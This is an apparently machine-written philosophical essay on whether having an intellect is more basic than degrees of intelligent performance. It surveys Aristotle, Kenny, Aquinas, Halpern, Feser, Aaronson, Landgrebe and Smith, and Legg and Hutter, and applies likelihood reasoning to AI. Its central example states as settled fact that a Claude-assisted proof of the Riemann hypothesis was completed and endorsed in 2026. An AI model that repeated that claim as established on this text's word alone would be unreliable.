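# Having intelligence and having more of it: whether the capacity comes before the degree, and what AI progress can show

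## What it means to have intelligence, and to have more of it

People use the word "intelligence" both for something that a being has or lacks and for something it can have more or less of. A teacher may call one pupil more intelligent than another, but would say that a stone has no intelligence, meaning that it lacks the capacity altogether rather than that it has very little. Philosophers disagree about how the two uses fit together. Some hold that a thing must first have an intellect, a power to think and understand, before it makes sense to call it more or less intelligent. Others hold that having intelligence is just performing well enough over a wide enough range of tasks. The disagreement is older than the computer, but artificial intelligence (AI) has sharpened it. AI systems keep getting better at work that people need intelligence to do, and if having an intellect is a separate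 matter, they could keep improving without coming any closer to having one.

A sleeping mathematician displays no intelligence, but nobody thinks she loses it when she falls asleep. A newborn displays hardly any more. Most people would still say the newborn has intelligence in some sense, but they would struggle to say how much. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than the mathematician does when awake, yet few people credit it with any intelligence.

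The fourth case is a current language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to answer and continue text. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, a model built by his employer Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof only as source code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, 2026). The communities around Lean and its mathematics library soon declared full confidence in the result, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026). People wonder whether the model has an intellect, though nobody would have wondered this about a human collaborator, and the quality of the proof does not obviously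 settle the question.

### Capacity, performance and degree

The *capacity for intelligence*, or *intellect*, is the power to think and understand at all, which a being may have while asleep, untaught or performing badly. *Performance*, or intelligent behaviour, is what a system does on tasks that people take to need intelligence, whatever produces it. The *degree* of intelligence is how well, or over how wide a range, a system performs on such tasks. The *capacity-first view* is that having an intellect is a separate and more basic fact than any degree of intelligent performance. The *degree-first view* is that to have intelligence is to perform, or be disposed to perform, well enough over a wide enough range of tasks.

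The words "or be disposed to" matter, because without them the degree-first view would imply that the mathematician has no intelligence while she sleeps. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions, such as the tendency of glass to break when something strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that both dispositions and abilities can exist when they are not being manifested, just as a glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf. It also distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it there and then. The sleeping mathematician is in much the same position, but the newborn is not, because she could not do mathematics even if she were awake and had a pencil.

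The two views disagree over whether "intelligent" and "more intelligent" are related like "warm" and "warmer" or like "able to swim" and "a better swimmer". A pan doesn't need a separate power of being warm before it can have a temperature, but a person must be able to swim before they can be a better or worse swimmer. Grammar alone cannot settle which pair intelligence resembles. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's division of concepts into those that classify things ("intelligent"), those that compare them ("more intelligent") and those that assign them numbers (IQ). "Warm", "warmer" and "temperature" fit the same division, so it doesn't show that the capacity comes before the degree.

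A philosopher can also draw a line between the intelligent and the unintelligent without holding that the capacity comes before the degree. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo proposes counting a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general, flexible, goal-directed and responsive to past experience. He offers this as a working characterisation for scientists, not a strict definition. Since behaviour can be more or less general and flexible, he considers two ways of treating degree. One is to say that nearly every living thing, including bacteria, has a little intelligence. The other, which he prefers, is a vague threshold that researchers would set where calling a system intelligent is useful to them. This threshold gives a yes-or-no answer of a kind, but it only divides a scale of performance and doesn't mark a separate underlying fact.

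### Aristotle's three stages

The idea that a power can exist without being exercised, and in more than one way, goes back to Aristotle. In *On the Soul*, he distinguishes three senses in which someone can be called "a knower". A person who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that he belongs to a kind of being that can acquire knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower because he can use that knowledge whenever he likes, if nothing prevents him. Someone who is now recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the full sense.

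The steps between these stages differ in kind. An untaught person must be changed repeatedly by instruction before he has learned. He does not change in that way when he starts to use what he has learned, and Aristotle thinks it is as absurd to say that a wise man is altered by using his wisdom as to say that a builder is altered by building a house. Later writers call the untaught person's condition "first potentiality" and the trained person's "second potentiality". In *Potentiality in Aristotle's Psychology and Ethics*, de Haas (2018) warns that this numbering comes from ancient commentators and that Aristotle may have had reasons to avoid it.

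The mathematician differs from the newborn because she has learned geometry and is not using it, while the child has yet to learn it. The child already has sight and hearing in the way the mathematician has geometry, because on Aristotle's account animals are born with their senses and need no teacher. The calculator fits nowhere in this series, because it produces what looks like the exercise of knowledge without ever having been a learner.

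De Haas also cites a passage in the *Protrepticus*, an early work, where Aristotle says that people use "more" in two senses, for what has a greater amount of something and for what has a better claim to the word. A mathematician at work is "more" a knower than the same mathematician asleep, although she knows no more theorems. So the three stages are not points on a scale of how much someone knows. The distinction is easy to miss when people say that machines are becoming "more intelligent", which may mean that the machines' scores have gone up or that they now deserve the word when they did not before.

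### Kenny's capacity for capacities

In *The Origin of the Soul*, a lecture from the early 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Kenny drew on Aristotle's untaught learner and proposed that the mind is the capacity to acquire intellectual abilities. Knowing English is one such ability, which a person exercises by speaking, reading and understanding it. Because abilities like this are themselves capacities, Kenny called the mind "a capacity for capacities". Philosophers also call this a *second-order capacity*. On this definition, babies have minds although they do not yet do anything intellectual. Kenny also separated the question of how a person inherits a particular IQ from the question of how a person inherits intelligence at all.

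By "intellectual" Kenny meant activities that involve operating with symbols, such as using language, solving a mathematical problem or painting a portrait. Computers operate with symbols too, but Kenny denied that they have minds, because the symbols are ours and mean nothing to the machine. He therefore added the condition that a being with a mind can acquire the ability to use symbols in such a way that its own activity gives them their meaning. This condition matters most for AI, because a program that can learn new skills seems to have a capacity to acquire abilities, and so only the condition about meaning could rule it out. In the discussion after the lecture, the cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins challenged Kenny on this point. Kenny had allowed that he would still claim to have a mind if a man from IBM turned up to service him, and Longuet-Higgins asked why the origin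 of an ordinary computer should then count against it. Kenny replied about another part of the computer analogy and did not answer that question.

Kenny distinguished a capacity from its *exercise* and its *vehicle*, which people confuse with it. Whisky has the power to intoxicate even while it is in the bottle, but the exercise of that power begins only when someone drinks it. The vehicle is the alcohol, which gives whisky this power and, unlike the power, can be weighed. For human intelligence, the exercise is intelligent behaviour and the vehicle is mostly the brain. Kenny thought that extreme behaviourists mistake the mind for its exercise and extreme materialists mistake it for its vehicle.

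The biologist C. H. Waddington objected that science had been trying to move away from capacities. When he began his career, the accepted explanation of why part of an embryo becomes the nervous system was that it had a "neurogenic potency", and he had spent years persuading people to look for the genes instead. Kenny replied that it is true that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, but he conceded that saying so gives no scientific information. Progress, he said, comes from matching particular exercises with particular vehicles, and distinguishing the capacity from both helps make clear what is being matched. This modest defence keeps the capacity distinct but gives it little role in explanation.

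### Three meanings of "more basic"

That exchange shows why "the capacity is more basic than the degree" needs unpacking. Someone who says it may have any of three claims in mind:

- The *definitional claim*: nobody can say what a degree of intelligence is without mentioning the capacity.
- The *explanatory claim*: a being performs intelligently because it has the capacity.
- The *knowledge claim*: one can find out whether a being has the capacity independently of how it performs.

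In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle notes that a thing may come first in definition, in the order of knowledge or in time. Later in the work, he applies such distinctions to capacities. He puts the exercise of a capacity before the capacity itself in definition, since "capable of building" just means able to build, and adds that knowledge of the exercise must come first as well. The exercise comes first in time, he says, in one way but not in another. This doesn't refute the claim that the capacity for intelligence comes before its degree in definition, because one could define thinking first, then the power to think, and only then how much of that power a being has. But it does make the claim that we know the capacity before the degree look less natural, at least to anyone who shares Aristotle's starting point.

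A person can accept any one of the three claims and reject the other two. A philosopher who defines "more intelligent" as "having an intellect and using it better" might agree with Waddington that capacities explain nothing, and hold that we can detect an intellect only by watching what its owner does. She would then accept only the definitional claim. The psychologist Edwin Boring, whose position Chen discusses, defined measurable intelligence as whatever intelligence tests test, without mentioning an intellect. A follower of Boring would accept only the explanatory claim if he supposed that some common power produces the scores but could infer that power only from the scores.

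The knowledge claim on its own is a stranger position, though a consistent one. A doctor might attribute an intellect to a newborn on the basis of the child's brain and species, while defining degree by test scores and believing that each skill the child later acquires has its own separate mechanism, so that no general capacity explains any of them. He presumably knows that brains of this kind go with intellects from what other people with such brains have done, so his knowledge depends on their performance, though not on this child's. A version of the knowledge claim that didn't rely on anyone's performance would be much harder to defend.

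An argument for one of these claims therefore doesn't by itself support the others. For example, the familiar idea that nothing can have more or less of a power it lacks is about definition. Someone could fully accept it and still hold that performance is the only way to tell who has the power.

### Evidence for something out of sight

If an intellect is more than performance, no one can observe it directly in another being. That need not put it beyond investigation, since doctors reason from fevers to infections they cannot see. The usual measure of how strongly an observation bears on a hypothesis is the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an observation E and a hypothesis H,

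likelihood ratio = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

If a wet umbrella stands in the hall on nine in ten rainy days and one in ten dry days, finding one there has a likelihood ratio of nine in favour of rain. A ratio above one supports the hypothesis, a ratio below one counts against it, and a ratio of exactly one means the observation has no bearing on it. The ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, and the hypothesis's final probability also depends on how probable it was beforehand.

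Behaviour is evidence of a capacity only if it is more likely with the capacity than without it, and people often consider only one of those two likelihoods. A calculator with an intellect would presumably get its sums right, but its circuits guarantee the right answer anyway, so the ratio of the likelihoods is about one and a correct sum is no evidence of an intellect. Likewise, a newborn's failure to speak is to be expected whether or not she has the capacity to learn a language, so it doesn't count against her having it. The evidence that she has it comes from other children, nearly all of whom began in the same state and went on to talk.

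A language model has no predecessors that everyone already agrees had intellects, so the evidence has to come from its own behaviour and internal workings. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is the hard part to estimate. It is the probability that a system with no intellect, trained as this one was, would contribute to such a proof. People who disagree about what the proof shows may well agree about the mathematics and differ over that probability.

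Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between symptoms and criteria. A *symptom* is evidence that people learn to rely on through experience, such as a red sky at night as a sign of good weather the next morning. A *criterion* is evidence that anyone who has the concept must already recognise, such as sunshine and a clear sky for good weather. Kenny holds that behaviour is a criterion of mental life. It is still only evidence, since a person can know a hymn for years and never sing it, but its link to mental life is part of what the words mean. If he is right, nobody had to discover by experiment that sensible conversation is evidence of a mind. This leaves open whether a criterion that people learned to apply to one another is still as strong when applied to a machine trained on their writing.

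Two separate questions remain. Is the capacity for intelligence prior to the degree, and if so in which sense? And can rising performance be evidence that a system has the capacity? The capacity could be prior and performance still be evidence of it, just as an infection can be prior to a fever and the fever still be evidence of the infection. The introduction by Hooke, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hermeneutics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates how the two questions can mix. Their working group had spent three years on the many senses of "intelligence" when ChatGPT appeared, sooner than many of them expected, and they reported that it "did not change the results of our research". In effect, they treated its fluency as about equally likely with or without the capacity for intelligence, because they thought a very complex rule-following device would produce it anyway. Yet they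 also wrote that a machine would have to manifest an intention toward truth before they could call it more than artificially intelligent, which leaves room for some performance to count as evidence, though they did not specify which.

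## The argument that the capacity comes first

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine thinks by having someone question it in writing and seeing whether they can tell it from a person. Mark Halpern (2006), in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, objected that this is not how people find out whether anyone thinks. A conversation may show the quality or depth of a man's thought, he wrote, "but not whether he is a thinking being at all". We take it for granted that he thinks once we see that he is human. If his answers make no sense, we suppose that he is stupid, injured, drugged or drunk, and it doesn't occur to us that he might not be a thinking being.

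On this account talk reveals only a degree of intelligence, and something else settles whether there is an intellect behind it. Halpern, the philosopher Edward Feser and the Vatican all argue in this spirit, though none of them lays the reasoning out in steps. It needs four premises:

1. A being can have an intellect while it performs badly or does not perform at all.
2. Something with no intellect can perform well.
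3. When a being with an intellect performs well, it does so because it has one.
4. No machine that only computes has an intellect, however well it performs.

If 1 and 2 are true, having an intellect is different from performing to any particular standard. If 3 is also true, the intellect is more basic than the performance. The conclusion that AI systems could keep improving without coming any closer to having an intellect follows only if 4 is added.

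### Having an intellect and performing badly

The claim that a being can have an intellect without using it seems true, but the degree-first view can already account for cases such as a sleeping mathematician. The claim is a problem for that view only if it also covers people who would perform badly in any circumstances, such as someone with severe and permanent brain damage.

Halpern supports this argument less than he seems to. He says that belonging to the human species settles whether someone is a thinking being, but he also says that if a person did nothing but reshuffle our own words, we might conclude that brain damage had "deprived" him of "his birthright ability to think". Someone deprived of an ability no longer has it, so the man's species shows only that he belongs to a kind whose members can normally think, not that he still can.

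*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, presents human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, and the capacity for understanding as intrinsic to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". Following the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, it gives this one faculty two ways of working. Intellect is the direct grasp of a truth, and reason is the step-by-step inquiry that leads to a judgement. Neither is defined by the number of tasks a person can do. The Vatican also has a moral purpose. It fears that people who think of intelligence as a function will value one another for the work they can do, and it insists on the dignity of the unborn and the unconscious. One can share that concern without accepting that an unconscious person has a hidden power to think, simply by denying that a person's worth depends on intelligence.

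The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attacked Halpern's appeal to species within months. Halpern had argued that Turing's test makes sense only because it compares an unknown, the machine, with a known, a human being. Aaronson answered in *Alan Turing, moralist* that the right comparison is between computers and humans *other than oneself*. He has no direct evidence that the people who comment on his blog think, but he assumes they do because their comments are witty and insightful, and in his experience that takes thinking. He asked why he should change his mind if one of them turned out to be a robot.

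One answer is that Aaronson's evidence that wit takes thinking comes entirely from human beings, and if he learned that a commenter was a robot, he would know that something other than a human brain had produced the wit. How much this should shake his confidence depends on what else can produce wit. Even so, his reply weakens the idea that species settles whether something has an intellect, regardless of how it performs. Being human is good evidence of an intellect because so many humans have shown that they have one. That is a reason to credit an intellect to a person who shows no sign of it, but not a reason to deny one to something that isn't human.

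Aaronson drew the moral lesson that we should judge others by their relevant behaviour and not by "inner essences" that we cannot know. He admitted that he had no argument for this principle that wasn't ultimately circular.

### Performing well without an intellect

Halpern imagines a man who owns the only copy of the first table of sines, the numbers that surveyors and navigators need for trigonometry. The man knows no mathematics, but he sells instant answers, and his customers take him for a prodigy. The people who compiled the table actually did the mathematics. Halpern makes the same argument about computers and about the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's imaginary case of a man who answers questions in a language he doesn't know by matching symbols. Halpern says machine intelligence is really "in the past", because brilliant people found ways to preserve fragments of intelligent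 action, and the machine plays them back.

The example shows that someone can give good answers without understanding any of them. But the man with the table cannot sell a sine that isn't in it, while a current language model can give a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before, so it cannot only be retrieving stored answers. Halpern might reply that the model has absorbed the writing of earlier generations, and he said that a machine would deserve to be called intelligent only if it gained true independence from the genius of its creators. But people learn from earlier generations too. Aaronson similarly complained that Halpern never asks whether the brain's own intelligence is a preserved fragment of its evolutionary past.

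Halpern's account of what thinking looks like causes him more trouble. He credits Turing with seeing that the characteristic sign of the ability to think is giving responsive answers, as opposed to correct ones. The replies must show an understanding of the remark that prompted them, and must not just rehash its words. His model is Cynthia Clay, who took part in a 1991 contest in which ten judges tried to tell programs from people. When a judge asked if she was familiar with *Hamlet*, she described a college kid who came home to find his mother married to his father's murderer, and added drily that one might say so. She had answered the thought in the question without repeating any of its key words. (Three of the judges took her for a computer.)

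By this standard, Halpern wrote, no computer had come close to real thinking. That was fair to the programs of the time, many of which repeated fragments of what people typed, but current language models answer such questions in their own words and stay on the subject. So either the sign has appeared and counts for something, or it was never a sign of thought. Halpern had left room for the second answer. He conceded that the failure of computers to pass Turing's test was an empirical fact that could change "tomorrow", but held that even plausible answers would not prove "active intelligence". He ended as an agnostic, saying that we have not achieved artificial intelligence and have no idea if we ever will, so he did not go as far as claiming that no computing machine has an intellect. But an agnostic should be able to say what would end his uncertainty. Halpern offered only responsiveness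 and independence, and he rejected responsiveness as proof before any machine had shown it.

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith separate performance from intelligence more precisely. In 2024, answering critics of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they wrote that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is certainly more capable at Go than humans. But they denied that it is more intelligent, because it cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered before. They take their criterion from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an organism behaves intelligently when it responds appropriately to a situation new to both it and its species, suddenly and without trial and error.

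An experimenter could test this whole criterion by giving a system a problem unlike anything in its training and allowing it a single attempt. Landgrebe and Smith also say that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts that pertain to its training material, and a machine's responses could disprove this claim too.

Scheler's definition is about living organisms, so a machine fails it automatically unless those words are dropped. It also leaves open how new a problem must be. Most games of Go soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and AlphaGo can handle those, but the rules and the aim stay the same, and Landgrebe and Smith evidently do not count such positions as new problems. The ban on trial and error excludes much of the best human work, since mathematicians spend years on approaches that fail. A new proof, whether by a person or a machine, is not evidence of sudden insight unless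 one knows how many attempts came before it.

A degree-first philosopher could agree with Landgrebe and Smith that AlphaGo is not more intelligent than a person, because it plays Go superbly but does nothing else, so its range is tiny. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon reports that in their book they divide human intelligence into two forms: the ability to adapt to new situations, which they find in all animals, and a very general capability for reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, which they find only in humans. Simon doubts that the second form is a single capability and suggests that it could equally be a cluster of abilities. If he is right, AlphaGo lacks many abilities that people have, but there need not be a separate capacity, an intellect, that it also lacks.

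### Skills that flow from a power

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) argues that intelligence is distinct from the skills it produces. He is answering an article in *Nature* which argued that AI does have human-level intelligence, and which defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Feser compares this to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. He also says the article confuses the nature of a thing with what follows from that nature. Water is clear, and liquid at room temperature, because of its chemical composition, but those features are not what makes it water, and heavy water has them too. In the same way, Feser says, skill in mathematics, language and science "flows" from intelligence without being its essence. He takes the essence to be a set of connected capacities: to form abstract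 concepts, to combine them into propositions, and to draw conclusions from those propositions by logic. A child who has the concepts of a dog and a mammal can grasp that dogs are mammals and, on hearing that Rex is a dog, work out that Rex is a mammal.

Feser supports this ordering by noting that immaturity or brain damage can keep the skills from appearing. But, as one of his readers noticed, the same conditions also stop people from forming concepts and reasoning. Feser could reply that the essence is the *capacity* to reason, which remains when something blocks its exercise, but a capacity for mathematics could remain in the same way. These cases illustrate how someone might have an intellect without using it, but they do not help decide which of a person's capacities is the basic one.

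The comparison with water raises another problem. Chemists found out what water is made of by studying what it does, and they can tell heavy water from ordinary water by weighing it. Feser demands that a definition of intelligence give us an independent way to tell who really has it. His own definition does so only if we can tell whether something forms concepts, and he describes no test for that.

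The image of flowing comes from Aquinas. In *Are the Soul's Powers Its Essence?* (published in English by Cambridge University Press in 2025), he treats the soul's powers as distinct from the soul but necessarily flowing from it. Intellect is one of these powers, and Feser extends the image to the skills that flow from the intellect. Aquinas starts from the principle that a power must belong to the same category as its act and, as he does elsewhere, reasons from what a power does to what it is.

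Anyone who wants to put the capacity first and claim the support of this tradition faces a difficulty, because Aquinas follows Aristotle in putting the exercise of a capacity before the capacity in definition and in knowledge. In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* called *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects?*, he explains that every power is for some act, and that we learn what the power is by looking at that act. To say what sight is, one must first say what seeing is. He applies the rule even to a person's knowledge of his own mind. In *Whether the intellectual soul knows itself by its essence?*, he concludes that the human intellect knows itself "not by its essence, but by its act". Socrates perceives that he has an intellectual soul because he perceives that he understands. The presence of his own mind is enough for this, but he would need "a careful and subtle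 inquiry" to learn what kind of thing a mind is.

The order in time is less simple. Aristotle says that in a single individual the capacity comes first, because a creature able to see exists before it sees anything. But the capacity came from something already active, as when one musician trains another. Some capacities even come after their own exercise, since people learn to play the harp by playing it. *Virtuous AI?* (Tabaczek, 2024) describes the same reversal in Aquinas's account of virtue. Followers of Aquinas hold that how a thing acts follows from what it is, but a person acquires a virtue, which is a habit, by repeatedly acting in a certain way.

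Aristotle also recognises a third kind of priority, which Koslicki, in *The Causal Priority of Form in Aristotle*, calls priority in substance, alongside priority in definition and in time. The exercise comes before the capacity in this sense too, because a capacity exists for the sake of its exercise. Aristotle says that animals have sight in order to see, rather than the reverse.

If even Socrates discovers his own intellect by using it, little remains of the claim that we can know whether a being has an intellect apart from what it does. The claim about definition holds in a weaker form, since the power to think can still be defined before its degree, as long as thinking is defined first. But a follower of Boring, who defines the degree by test scores, can do so without mentioning a power.

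The sense of priority that this tradition can best defend is explanatory, meaning that a power explains its acts. Aquinas says that an act is later "in existence" than the power behind it, although it is prior "in intention and logically", and it is hard to deny that anyone who understands something was able to understand it. But the explanation is thin until someone says what the ability consists in, as Waddington complained about capacities in general. The claim also creates a slight difficulty for Feser. If powers explain acts, then acts are evidence of powers, and whether an AI system has an intellect would depend on what best explains what it does, whereas Feser denies that the question is of this kind.

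### Why priority does not rule machines out

Even if the capacity comes before the degree, it doesn't follow that machines lack the capacity. An animal must be able to swim before it can be a better swimmer than another, but we can't infer from this which animals can swim. A philosopher could accept that people may have an intellect and perform badly, that mindless things may perform well, and that an intellect explains the performance of those who have one. She could still hold that training gives a language model an intellect, which explains its good answers. Tabaczek, who works within Aquinas's framework, treats what kind of thing an AI system is as a separate question. He concludes that a machine with properly human virtues is highly unlikely, which is a weaker claim than saying that the framework makes one impossible.

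The argument also needs the premise that no machine that only computes has an intellect, however well it performs. The Vatican asserts something close to this, that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think". Its reasons are mostly differences between people and machines, for instance that AI has no body and that its training is unlike a child's growth through lived experience. These differences are real, but they bear on whether AI has *human* intelligence rather than on whether it has an intellect at all. Aquinas, for example, held that angels have intellects but no bodies.

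Feser supports the premise with an analogy to stage magic. Performers such as Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and illusion to produce effects that look magical. However good their tricks become, we know that they are only simulating magic, because nothing in their methods could produce the real thing. Feser grants that real magic doesn't exist, but says that these tricks wouldn't count as magic even if it did. He argues that AI likewise simulates intelligence by means that require no intelligence on the machine's part. An algorithm responds to the physical properties of words and not to what they mean. The word "love" usually goes with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the word can, without grasping the concept, produce the kind of text a person would write.

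Feser concludes from this that the dispute is conceptual, not about the best explanation of the evidence. Calling Penn and Teller illusionists is a conceptual point about their methods, not a hypothesis to account for what the audience saw. He thinks that "AI only simulates intelligence" is a point of the same kind.

The analogy works only if purely physical means rule out thinking, as they rule out magic. Some words apply because of how a thing came about. A perfect copy of a signature is still a forgery, and a trick done with hidden wires isn't magic, because "magic" means something that ordinary physical means cannot do. But words like "fly" apply because of what happens, whatever the means, so an aeroplane flies although it doesn't flap its wings. Neurons also respond to physical and chemical properties and not to meanings, and people with neurons think. If that is because human thought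 involves something more than neurons, Feser has to show this separately, since the analogy with conjuring doesn't show it.

Feser has held this view through great changes in what machines can do. Mind Matters (2019), a website sceptical of claims for AI, endorsed his stage-magic argument in April of that year. That September, Mind Matters (2019) printed a passage from an article in which Feser presented the economist Gary Smith's argument that a computer scanning a story about betrayal will fail to detect the theme if the story doesn't contain the word "betrayal". Contrary to that prediction, current language models find such themes without difficulty. In 2026 Feser still says that programs can often be "tripped up", revealing that they don't understand. He adds that more data or a better algorithm might get round such failures, but would only make the simulation more convincing.

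These two statements do not sit well together. Suppose that a program without understanding would miss the theme of betrayal 60% of the time, and a program with understanding 10% of the time. A miss is then six times as likely without understanding as with it. But the program without understanding finds the theme 40% of the time and the other program 90% of the time, so finding it has a likelihood ratio of 90/40, or 2.25, in favour of understanding. The figures are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them:

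if P(failure if no understanding) > P(failure if understanding),

then P(success if understanding) > P(success if no understanding).

The second line follows because the probabilities of success and failure add up to one. Anyone who treats a failure as evidence against understanding must therefore treat a success as at least some evidence for it. Feser can avoid this by saying that the failures only illustrate what he already knows on conceptual grounds. But then he gives machine understanding a probability of zero from the start, and no observation can raise that probability.

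An anonymous reader asked under Feser's post whether there is any specific behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never produce. The post does not name one. If a machine solved a problem unlike anything in its training at the first attempt, Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up their reason for denying it intelligence, but nothing a machine did would have this effect on Feser. He could still be right, because no experiment can refute a true conceptual claim, just as no survey will find a married bachelor. But he has to support his premise by argument alone.

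Landgrebe and Smith also argue that no machine will ever satisfy Scheler's criterion. They say engineers can build a device to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and nobody can model a system as complex as the one behind human intelligence. Simon replies to a related argument, which he attributes to their earlier work. According to that argument, people cope in a world full of systems that no computer could model, such as the weather, so their brains cannot be computers. He says people don't cope if "cope" means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, and a computer might cope too if it means something less. Landgrebe and Smith respond that they never made the argument he attributes to them. Simon's point still matters for Scheler's criterion, because people often handle new situations badly, and it would be unfair to hold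 machines to a higher standard.

Feser's deeper reason for ruling machines out comes from an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which agrees with "plus" for small numbers and then departs from it:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than N; otherwise x quus y = 5.

Suppose a calculator has only ever handled numbers smaller than N. Kripke's function "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are smaller than N, and 5 otherwise. Every answer the calculator has given fits both functions, so its record doesn't settle whether it has been adding or "quadding". Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, argues that no other physical fact about the machine settles it either. An engineer could predict the next answer by examining the wiring. But if that answer were going to be 5, she couldn't tell from the wiring whether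 it was a faulty sum or a correct result for quus.

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, James Ross argues that human thought is definite in a way that no physical process can be. Someone who squares a number is definitely squaring, and not doing something else that happens to have given the same results so far. Ross concludes that such thinking cannot be wholly physical. If he is right, a purely physical machine never really adds or reasons, however many correct answers it produces.

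*Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser 2013) reports an objection from the physicist Robert Oerter. Hilda, a human being who can add, has also done only a limited number of sums, and the physical facts about her brain settle whether she is computing plus or quus no better than the facts about a calculator do. Oerter accuses Ross of applying the argument to the machine but not to the human. Ross's defenders have to say that we know, apart from the physical facts, that people really do add. Perhaps each of us does know this in our own case, as Socrates perceives that he understands. But we don't know it about Hilda in that way, so we must rely on what she does and on her resemblance to ourselves. We are then making the comparison Aaronson proposed, between a machine and humans other than oneself. Feser also defends the argument against several philosophers, including Robert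 Pasnau and Paul Churchland, so it is far from generally accepted.

Even if Ross is right that thinking is not wholly physical, it doesn't follow that no machine could think. Another of Feser's readers pointed out that on the Christian view God creates a soul for each new human being, and asked how we know that He would not give one to a sufficiently sophisticated robot. Someone replied that human beings are natural substances with powers built in, while a machine has only the form that its makers impose on it. If Ross and this reply are both right, no machine could think. But the reply is a claim about what artefacts are, and it doesn't depend on any view about the capacity for intelligence and its degree.

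## The argument that there is only degree

If the degree-first view is right, Feser and his readers are arguing about a separate capacity that doesn't exist. Once a system performs well enough, nobody needs to ask whether God or an engineer has also given it an intellect. There are several arguments for this view, and some are more compatible with a separate capacity than they first appear.

### Whether a capacity can come in degrees

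David Barack and Andrew Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it is not a capacity. They consider a cook who can make pancakes, but not tasty ones. Whether he has the capacity to make pancakes depends on what counts as success. If any pancake counts, he has it, and it hardly matters whether we call it a capacity or a disposition. If only a good pancake counts, he lacks the capacity, although he is plainly better at the job than someone who can't make pancakes at all. Barack and Jaegle say that intelligence covers the whole range from dismal performance to the best possible, whereas a capacity with a high standard for success does not. They conclude that "capacities do not admit of graded potentials".

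Someone who thinks the capacity comes before the degree can answer with Kenny's distinction between a capacity and its exercise. Either the cook can make pancakes or he can't, but how well he makes them varies, so the degrees belong to the exercise.

This answer isn't quite right. When a champion swimmer and a beginner are both asleep, neither is exercising an ability, but the champion is still the better swimmer. The difference must lie in what they are able to do. A more careful answer is that a capacity is either present or absent and, where it is present, can be stronger or weaker. A bridge either can carry traffic or cannot, and one that can may carry ten tonnes or forty. So ordinary capacities come in degrees, and the argument works only against capacities defined by a high standard of success. Barack and Jaegle partly concede this when they say their account would also apply to a capacity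 with a low threshold. Kenny's threshold is about as low as possible, because newborn babies meet it.

Barack and Jaegle also need a threshold. They point out that a rock does not play tennis extremely poorly, because it has no potential to play at all. So even on their account, a yes-or-no question comes before any question of degree, but it is a separate question for each task, such as playing tennis or making pancakes. They deny that a single power lies behind all the tasks, and they think intelligence is so tied to particular tasks that agents cannot be compared on a common scale.

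They also deny that intelligence belongs to the agent alone. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but no one or two of them can. Similarly, they argue, a person's disposition to solve problems belongs to the person together with her surroundings, her language and her tools. Asking whether a language model has intelligence by itself would then be like asking whether the socket lights bulbs by itself. But the pen, paper and library that help a mathematician to prove a theorem would not help a stone to prove one. The mathematician must contribute something that the stone does not, and a capacity-first philosopher will say that this is her intellect.

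### A score for every agent

A purer version of the degree-first view has no threshold. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expresses it as a number. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right.

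The measure adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment, giving simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and yields the next action, possibly with some chance involved.
- μ (mu) is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
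- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Because of the minus sign, each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong.

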